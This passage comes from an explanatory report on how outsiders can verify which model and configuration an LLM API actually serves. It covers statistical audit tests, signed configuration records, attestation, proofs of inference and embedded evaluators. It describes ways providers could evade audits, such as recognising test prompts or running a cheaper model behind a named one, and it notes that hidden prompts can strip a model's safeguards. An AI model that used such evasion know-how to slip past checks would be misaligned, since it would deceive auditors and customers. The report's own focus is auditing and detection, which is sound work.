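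Counting identical answers wouldn't work. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so two samples of 250 may not have a single answer in common even if the same model wrote both. The test needs a measure of partial similarity, which statisticians call a kernel. The one that worked best was very simple. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

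k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

where 1{...} is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. For answers to different prompts, k is 0.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between the two:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the service, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the same model wrote both sets of answers, they are about as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms roughly cancel.

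Suppose the reference returns "a large bank" and "a large firm", and the service returns "the old bank" and "the old firm". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. The four pairs with one answer from each side match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The estimated discrepancy is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

The tester still has to judge whether a discrepancy of 3 is large. Under the null hypothesis, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, so the tester can shuffle them and compute the discrepancy again. This is a permutation test, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, with discrepancies of 3, 0 and −3, so p is 1/3, too high to reject the null hypothesis. With 250 answers on each side, the tester can shuffle the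 labels a thousand times. If only eight shuffles match or exceed the real discrepancy, p is 0.008, low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 1% level.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on versions of five Llama and Mistral models that they had altered. Some versions stored their weights in fewer bits, and others added a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The median power was 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%, but the test was much less able to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Replacing the model entirely was easier to detect, with a power of 100% for every pair outside the Llama family and about 75% for close relatives, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

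More than half the time, the test also detected fine-tuning on a thousand programming examples, even though the prompts had nothing to do with programming. Training for one purpose apparently changes answers to unrelated prompts too, which helps explain why a few snippets of Wikipedia are enough for the test.

### Eleven of 31 Llama services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model at one hosting company. Many hosts run models at 16-bit precision, which customers generally accept, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference. For the smaller models, they used programming tasks and general instructions as well as the Wikipedia prompts. Each test cost less than a dollar.

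| Hosting company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

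At the time, only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any practice that could alter the answers. Together mentioned quantisation and still passed every test. Fireworks mentioned a form of caching and was one of five companies with flagged endpoints. The other four had disclosed no such practice.

A flag shows that the answers differ from both references, but not why. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. The printed samples suggest a smaller change than a swapped model. When continuing a passage about a book of interviews, the reference gave varying publishers and years, while Perplexity's version gave St. Martin's Press and 1988 all three times. A lower sampling temperature could cause this without any change to the weights, though the researchers had requested the same temperature everywhere.

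A flag doesn't mean worse answers either. On the programming tasks, the discrepancy between two versions of a model explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, shifted most of the querying from the service to the tester's own copy of the model. They took 100 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT, sent each to the service once, and collected 100 answers to each from that copy.

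The reference model then scores every answer. At each point in a text it ranks all possible next tokens by probability, so the token that actually appears may be its first choice or its fortieth. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A high score means that the reference would have been unlikely to write that answer. For each question, the tester computes

r = (number of reference answers with a lower score) / 100

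and breaks ties at random. If the service runs the same model, its answer is as likely to come 5th among the reference answers as 50th or 95th, so the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the n values sorted from smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they stray from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

If the service's model often picks words that the reference finds unlikely, too many values of r lie near 1 and ω² grows.

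Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test. For 8-bit copies it was between 0.05 and 0.13, which is hardly better than chance. A customer can't rely on either test to detect that a host has moved to 8-bit weights, though this may not matter much for many uses because the answers barely change. Hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards were far easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

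The researchers also ran their test on live services, where it rejected Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita. The MMD test led to the same conclusion.

### When only some requests go to another model

A service may send only a share ε of its requests to some other model R. Its answers then follow the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

When ε is small, averages over all the answers barely change, so it works better to look for individual answers that the named model would almost never give.

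Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do this with a method called IRIS. They ask for random numbers or strings, such as eight random digits. Language models are bad at being random, and each is bad in its own way. A classifier trained on samples from the reference and from possible substitutes scores how unusual each string would be for the named model, and a string above a set threshold counts as a "tell". If the substitute produces a tell with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in m requests is

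1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ

With ε = 10% and q = 50%, 59 requests give a 95% chance. If the share drops to 5%, the tester needs 119.

This works only if the named model almost never produces a tell. If 1% of its answers contained one, a test of 59 requests would produce at least one tell 45% of the time, even if the named model answered every request. The tester would then have to require several tells before concluding that another model was involved, and so collect more answers. In the worst case, where the two models' answers overlap heavily, halving the share quadruples the number of requests needed.

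Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on mixtures they made from real answers by 17 models, collected through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts. With 80 requests, 30% of them answered by another model, IRIS detected the mixing 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. It also estimated the other model's share to within about four percentage points. But these figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which IRIS can't separate well. Many of these pairs are closely related models, and a cheaper model from the same family is a likely substitute.

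They also compared hosts that offered the same open-weight model. The answers were distinguishable in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, which the researchers attributed to quantisation and low-level software. Gao and colleagues' result from summer 2024 was evidently not a one-off.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for unusual answers to ordinary prompts. They run a local copy of the named model and compute the surprisal s of each token in an answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. From this they subtract H, the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point. They add up the differences and divide by the standard deviation:

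z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

An answer from the right model usually has a z close to 0, and the researchers treat anything above 3 as atypical. A host that uses a higher temperature makes all its answers more surprising, so they first find the temperature at which the batch's z values balance out around zero, and then count the atypical answers. They set the limit on that count so that the real model would exceed it at most 5% of the time under each of 16 to 19 honest set-ups, which vary in temperature, system prompt, precision and repetition penalty.

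On 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. The test's power to detect a substitution depended heavily on which model replaced the named one. The table shows this power for Qwen3.8-27B, with answers of up to 400 tokens, when another model answered 10% of the requests.

| Model that answered 10% of requests | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
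|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same older model run by two companies, and the results are almost opposite. How a company runs a model can evidently affect the test result as much as which model it runs.

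Allowing for honest differences also reduces a test's statistical power. Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD test and the rank-based test and calibrated both on the same range of honest set-ups. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test ever detected a 10% share.

### How an honest service can fail

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that changed the system prompts of five small open models but not their weights. Any rejection therefore wrongly indicated that the model had been substituted. The table shows how many of the five models each test rejected.

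| System message added | MMD test | Rank-based test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The tool-choice test is their own. It ignores the wording of answers and records which tool a model calls. Each of 20 tasks offers several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and asks for something neutral, such as scheduling a meeting. Models have stable preferences among such tools. The researchers repeat each task 50 times, in a random order of tools, and compute how often the model picks each one. If φ is the resulting list of shares, the statistic is

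T = Σ (φ_reference − φ_service)²

and shuffling the labels gives a p-value as before. With these 1,000 requests, the test separated all 630 pairs among 36 models and never rejected a model that they compared with itself. Half as many requests still separated 99.84% of the pairs.

Hidden additions to the prompt seem to be common. Wang and colleagues compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the number of tokens they had sent, and 44% of the endpoints didn't match the model's official format. They then ran all three tests on nine endpoints. The MMD test rejected eight, the rank-based test seven and the tool-choice test two. Nobody outside the hosts knows which results are right. The five or six additional rejections from the other tests may be false positives, or they may reflect real changes that don't affect the choice of a calendar.

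Whether a test should be sensitive to the system prompt depends on what the customer relies on. Someone who wants to know if a host runs the right weights is better off with a test that the system prompt doesn't affect. But Fable 5's self-harm results in the Claude app depend heavily on that app's system prompt, so a customer who relies on those results needs a test that can detect when the prompt is missing.

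Sampling settings also cause false positives. Many hosts apply penalties that reduce repetition in a model's output. When Mei and colleagues left these penalties out of their calibration, their test flagged the developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B 27% of the time on short answers. With the penalties included, the rate fell to 3.5%.

Precision is harder to classify, because a host may have promised only a model's name. Five hosts in the same study ran Gemma-4-31B with 4-bit weights, and the test flagged them between 2% and 53% of the time on long answers. Four of the five also ignored the temperature in the request, so precision may not be the main cause of the flags. Hardware also has a small effect. When Zhu and colleagues moved Llama 3.2 3B from one Nvidia chip to another, the MMD test flagged it in 14% of trials and the rank-based test in 9%, instead of the intended 5%.

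Sometimes a trivial difference causes a rejection. The MMD test rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so almost nothing lined up with the reference. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

A model's answers depend on earlier text in the conversation, so a long conversation can make a test reject the correct model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked nine models questions at the end of long conversations and compared the answers with reference answers from fresh ones. The MMD test wrongly rejected every correctly labelled model, in 55% to 100% of repetitions. One Gemma model, asked for a random digit, answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones.

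Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official service at about the same time, collect four answers at each turn, and rank the suspect answer among them. On two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, this test wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest conversations. After four turns and 16 reference answers, it detected 81% of conversations in which another model had taken over. The timing of the reference answers matters. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the answers being tested, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations with Sonnet.

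A rise in the false positive rate can make a public list of offenders mostly wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 hosts substitute models and a test with 80% power flags eight of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test also flags four or five honest hosts. If undisclosed system prompts raise that rate to 30%, it flags 27 honest hosts, and more than three-quarters of the accusations are false. If a test flags a host, the tester should therefore ask the host about its prompt, precision and sampling, and repeat the test with the same settings on the reference model, before accusing the host of substitution.

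### Reaching the right account

All these tests describe the service that one account receives. That is enough if the service picks a model separately for each request, because every request is another chance to reach the substitute model. But an A/B test keeps each account in one arm. If an arm holds 2% of accounts, a tester with a single account has a 2% chance of being in it, even after 10,000 requests.

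With n independent accounts, the chance that at least one is in the arm is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 accounts. An arm with 0.1% of accounts would take 2,995.

The accounts count as independent only if the provider's software assigns them separately. If it puts a whole company in one arm of the test, 149 accounts at that company provide no more information than one. The accounts must also be eligible, so those opened last year can't be used to detect a test that covers only new subscribers.

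The statistical test can miss an account that is in the arm. If it has 80% power for each account, the tester needs 186 accounts for a 95% chance of detecting the arm. False positives are a bigger problem. Of 149 accounts, about three would be in the arm, and at a 5% false positive rate the other 146 would produce about seven false alarms. The tester could lower the rate for each account to 0.05/149, or about 0.03%, but would then need more answers from every account to keep the same power. Even at 250 answers each, 149 accounts would need 37,250 requests. On a $20 monthly plan, one month's subscriptions would cost $2,980.

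A research group could afford this, but few customers could justify it. It may be easier to recruit volunteers who already have accounts and ask them all to send the same prompts. The researchers could then compare answers across accounts, without any outside reference. A small group whose answers differ from everyone else's might be in a test arm, but the difference could also come from a plan, country or personal setting they share.

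### Closed models have no public reference copy

Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-6 Sol and run it as a reference. Testers can instead compare the official service with a reseller, with another account or cloud platform, or with its own answers from last month. These comparisons can reveal differences or changes, but they can't establish that the official service runs the model described in its system card. If a provider had served everyone a slightly different model from the one it described since the first day, all these comparisons would pass. To rule that out, outsiders need evidence from the provider, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it runs.

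Resellers are the easiest case to test because the official service can act as the reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. They collect 1,000 reference answers to each of five such prompts, mostly through official APIs, and can reuse these answers in later tests. They then send each prompt to the reseller 50 times. They compare the two sets of answers to each prompt with a chi-squared test, and combine the five p-values so that a clear difference on one prompt can outweigh the lack of one on the other four.

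Miao and colleagues tried their test on 240 pairings of 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and its 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But they also found that changed settings could make the test reject the right model, and a rejection doesn't show whether the settings or the model changed.

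Some resellers sell a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Wang et al., 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer leading models. Of the 24 endpoints in its identity check, 45.8% failed, and one sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The study also used Model Equality Testing, with the official services as references, and the results broadly supported these findings. Wang and colleagues warn that passing this test doesn't prove that a provider serves the advertised model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled questions. A provider that recognises a test can also answer it differently from ordinary requests.

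To detect changes over time, the tester uses the service's own past as the reference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry far more information than the token itself. These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests share the same chips. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

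S = average over tokens of |ā₁ − ā₂|

In experiments on small open models, a test based on log probabilities could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, using it to check a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. However, only 23% of the reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability, so a tiny change in the model can alter the answer. The researchers ran it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

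Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is mildly reassuring about the API, but the result doesn't cover ChatGPT.

The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. A speed-up like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.2 might trigger the same alert as a replacement. The researchers asked some of the companies what had changed. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

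## Evidence from the provider's side

A provider can learn which configuration answered a request without statistical tests, because its own software selected it. Convincing an outsider who has reason to doubt the company's word is harder. The provider can offer evidence ranging from a name shown beside an answer to a mathematical proof, but the strongest technical evidence takes the most computation and covers only part of the configuration.

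### Labels and changelogs

Asking a model to identify itself provides almost no evidence. Cai and colleagues asked several open models questions such as "Who developed you?" 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer. When asked about their size or precision, the models were right less than 5% of the time. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models generally agreed that they were Meta's Llama if the system prompt described them that way.

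Labels are better evidence because the serving software writes them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in the response | Which model answered, including after a fallback | System prompt, classifier versions, experiment arm |
| Fallback notice or refusal category | That a classifier intervened | The classifier's version and how strict it was |
| Configuration fingerprint | That something behind the name changed | What changed |
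| Dated changelog | When an announced change took effect | Experiments and anything the provider didn't announce |

In 2023, OpenAI added a field called system_fingerprint to its API to identify the configuration behind each response. When the value changes, developers have good reason to rerun their tests. But OpenAI did not publish what the values meant, so developers can't tell whether a change reflects new server software or a new model.

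An accurate model label may not reveal a fault. During Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, for example, "Sonnet 4" would have been the correct label even for the bad answers from the wrong servers.

Some APIs also return log probabilities. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 possible tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. A dishonest provider that recognises test prompts can still cheat by running the real model only for those prompts and returning its log probabilities.

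Another weakness of a changelog is that the provider can edit it or contradict it elsewhere. For example, one DeepSeek page still describes the redirection that another page lists as cancelled.

### A signed record of the configuration

A provider can make its statements much harder to change later by using a hash, the kind of function that assigns users to experiment arms. An invented provider, Northlight, sells a model called N-4. For each configuration it writes a record R, which lists the snapshot and a hash of its weights, the precision, the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the classifier versions, the fallback model, the experiment arms, the account tier and the region. Then it computes

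h = SHA256(R, s)

where s is a long random string that it keeps secret. It publishes h in a dated public log. Without s, an outsider who knew everything except the experiment arms could hash all the possible combinations, perhaps only 81 of them, and see which one matched.

Northlight attaches h and a digital signature to every answer. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. It covers h, the time, the request and the answer, so Northlight can't later claim that it sent the answer under a different record. When an auditor asks about an answer, Northlight hands over R and s. The auditor recomputes the hash from them and checks that it matches the one on the answer and was in the log beforehand. Changing one character of R would change the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same hash.

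Customers benefit even if no auditor opens the record. Two colleagues can compare identifiers to learn whether they have the same declared configuration. Northlight could also print h beside each result in its system card, so a hospital could check whether its own answers carry the identifier of the tested configuration. The record has to leave out personal details such as stored memories, or every user would have a different identifier.

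None of this proves that the record is true. Northlight could sign a record that names N-4 and run the cheaper N-3. That would be riskier than leaving a help page vague, because one leaked server log could expose the dated, signed statement as false. A record can also be incomplete. If it has no field for changes to the model's activations, Northlight could weaken some answers without changing h. An auditor therefore also needs to see the serving software to find out what can alter an answer.

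A/B tests are easier to check, because the user's identifier and the test's salt determine which arm the user is in. Northlight could publish a hash of the salt before a test and the salt itself afterwards. Users who knew their identifier and the range of buckets in each arm could then calculate which arm they had been in.

Northlight may also want to show an auditor its system prompt without revealing how its classifiers work. It can hash each field together with a separate random string, then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. With eight fields, this takes three rounds, so the auditor can check one field against the final hash using only that field, its random string and three other hashes.

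### Watermarks in reasoning summaries

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link text to a particular model without access to the provider's servers. The method uses the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside an answer while hiding the full reasoning.

Before deployment, a trusted auditor gets access to each of the provider's models. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of vocabulary tokens for each model, then trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes the model use those tokens slightly more often. The provider switches the adapter on only while the model writes the summary, so it doesn't affect the wording of the answer.

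To check a summary, the auditor counts the tokens that are on the claimed model's list, C, and computes

Z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for that model's summaries of the same length. In an invented case, genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 80 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with only 50 has a Z of −3.75, so it probably came from another model. By comparing the scores for all the lists, the auditor can also guess which one.

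The method reliably detected substitute models from other families or of other sizes, with few false alarms. It was less reliable when software rewrote the summary or someone tried to forge the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also note that the test certifies only the summary, not the answer. A provider could have a cheap model do the reasoning and write the answer, then use the named model only for the summary. That could still save money, because a summary is usually much shorter than the reasoning.

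The provider also has to cooperate, and the adapter has to run without revealing the key or the word lists to the provider. The method therefore suits a contract or a voluntary audit better than catching an unwilling reseller. It identifies a model by family and size, so it can't show which system prompt or classifier applied.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. A customer can ask the chip what is running there, a process called attestation:

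1. The provider loads its serving software into the protected area, and the chip computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. The software loads the model's weights and stops if they don't match a hash written into its code.
3. The customer sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a key that its manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report.
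5. The customer checks the signature and the measurement, then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

This method runs the model only once, as usual, and most of the extra work is encryption. According to Cai and colleagues, it reduces performance less than a cryptographic proof does but depends heavily on specific infrastructure. A large model runs on many chips, and all the chips and the connections between them need protection.

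Customers have to trust the manufacturer. They also have to trust that the hardware is secure against physical attacks by the provider, which keeps the machine in its own building.

Closed models pose a further problem because nobody outside the company knows what the measurement should be. An evaluator could solve this by publishing the measurement of the system it tested. A customer could then confirm that the weights were the ones evaluated, without learning anything else about them.

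### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone check that the provider did a calculation correctly, without revealing the model's weights or relying on the chip.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If a provider says that C is the product of A and B, each with n rows and n columns, the ordinary way to confirm it takes about n³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers v and test whether

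A(Bv) = Cv

which takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks, arranged so that the checker never sees the tables.

In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that applies this to a large model. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider first commits to a model with a short fingerprint of its exact weights, then proves that this model produced each response. The provider serves answers as normal and later runs the prompts and answers through the prover in batches. The customer checks each proof against the fingerprint on an ordinary processor.

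The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, so the prover can skip most of them. The costs come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| Step | Cost with Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
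| Proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

FlashProve is a big advance. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an earlier figure of 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, though on a single processor core. But FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens per request, roughly 750 words, and a chat app's system prompt can be longer. Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, has a limit of 16,000 tokens, and noze describes Attestable's benchmarks as alpha results.

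Methods that require less computation give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on services that already compute on prompts they can't read, and uses that secrecy to check the computation. One version was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama-2-7B.

A proof that a protocol is sound doesn't guarantee that the software implementing it is correct. FlashProve's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove its protocol sound and to write a slow reference verifier. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

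Proving an answer takes 72 times the normal GPU time, so nobody will prove every one, but a random sample may be enough. If an outsider chose 1 request in 1,000 after the answers had gone out, and the provider had to prove those, the provider's GPU time would rise by about 7%. At a million requests a day, that would mean 1,000 proofs. If the provider had substituted another model on 1% of requests, the chance that all 1,000 proofs missed it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if a change affected only 0.03% of requests, the share Anthropic expected for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, a day's sample would miss it 74% of the time.

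### The same weights under different rules

A proof of inference shows that weights W produced answer y from input x. But x includes the system prompt and any stored memories as well as the user's question. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a customer couldn't determine which of the two had answered, even from a flawless proof that those weights were used. The same proof would hold for Fable 5 with or without the Claude app's system prompt, which made a large difference to its self-harm results.

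A proof of inference would detect a fallback, since the fallback runs on another model's weights. It would also detect two of the three methods that Anthropic named for its hidden safeguard, steering vectors and extra trained weights, because both change the calculation. It would not detect the third, a modified prompt, unless the provider had also committed to the text that went into the model. A proof also can't cover a request that a classifier refuses before the model runs, because no inference takes place.

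Providers could extend the proof to the classifier's output, since a classifier is also a model, and they could commit to the system prompt and the routing rules. In the notation c = F(n; a, l, t, r), they would be proving that they had applied F correctly. But the account a and the place l come from the provider's own records. If those records put a British user in Ireland, the proof would still be valid and would show that the provider applied the Irish rules. Cryptography can't establish whether the records are accurate, so someone has to check them separately.

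### Evaluators inside the companies

People who work inside a company can, in principle, examine all of F. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions.

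Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

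OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four outside groups. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two assessments.

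| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
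| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, a handful of models, nothing published about internal-only models |

None of these assignments checks what customers receive. OpenAI describes the initial focus as alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". Transluce's terms don't mention account tiers, regions or experiments. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR's access at Anthropic is broader and might extend to live configurations, but its November report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

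Apollo Research comes closest to the subject in an earlier essay, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. An evaluator can't determine this by studying one training run.

A proper inspection would start from live traffic. A provider with four account tiers, five regions and three surfaces would have 60 combinations to check. An evaluator could sample 300 random requests from each, or 18,000 in total, and use software to compare the configuration that ran with the one in the published claim. If a combination's 300 requests showed no mismatches, its true mismatch rate would probably be below about 1%. The evaluator would need to draw the sample, because a provider could leave out requests that would reveal a mismatch.

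The evaluator would also need to talk to staff, who know about exceptions that the records omit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee without the company's advance approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

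Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its access. The problem of access is hard to solve while the arrangement is voluntary. The social ties matter less for checking configurations than for judging how dangerous a model is, because a second evaluator could repeat a configuration check on the same records and should get the same result.

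### Secrecy, privacy and probing

Anthropic says it redacted parts of METR's report because the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible for details of how it trains models, but much less persuasive for the date of a system prompt change or the existence of an experiment. Still, providers have some reason to be careful with technical metadata. Cai and colleagues recount that researchers used a setting in several APIs to reconstruct a model's full token probabilities, and that major providers then removed or restricted the setting.

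Privacy is a limited obstacle because an auditor can check most of a configuration without reading the conversation. But a record that a self-harm classifier fired reveals something about the user even with no text attached, so an auditor should get such sensitive records without names, or only as totals. Trusted hardware that prevents the provider from reading prompts also prevents the kind of misuse review Anthropic does with Fable 5, unless the monitoring software runs inside the protected area too.

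Proving every answer with cryptography takes so much computing that providers have a good reason not to do it. Signed records take little, because a hash and a signature need a tiny fraction of the computing time of a model's answer. Most of the work is keeping an accurate inventory of every prompt, classifier and experiment, which a provider also needs to find faults.

The most serious objection to detailed labels is that they could help attackers probe safeguards. An identifier that changes whenever a classifier fires would help them as much as a visible notice. Northlight could prevent this by hashing each answer's record with a new random string, so that the code looks different every time and only the auditor can learn what it stands for. Customers would then be unable to compare those codes themselves. This protection is useful only for safeguards that the provider hides, because if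 the app already shows a notice when a classifier fires, a changed identifier gives attackers no new information.

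## What the law requires providers to disclose and keep constant

The law mostly lets providers decide how much evidence to give outsiders about their configurations, and they could give much better evidence than they do. None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires a provider to serve everyone the same configuration under one model name, or to tell each user which configuration they are using. The duties these rules impose depend on what each one regulates, and none of them regulates the model name.

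| Rule | What it regulates | Which change creates a duty | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model, throughout its life | One that makes the documentation out of date | The EU's AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The most capable models and their versions | One that undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
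| California's SB 53 | Frontier models and statements about their risks | A new or "substantially modified" model | The public |
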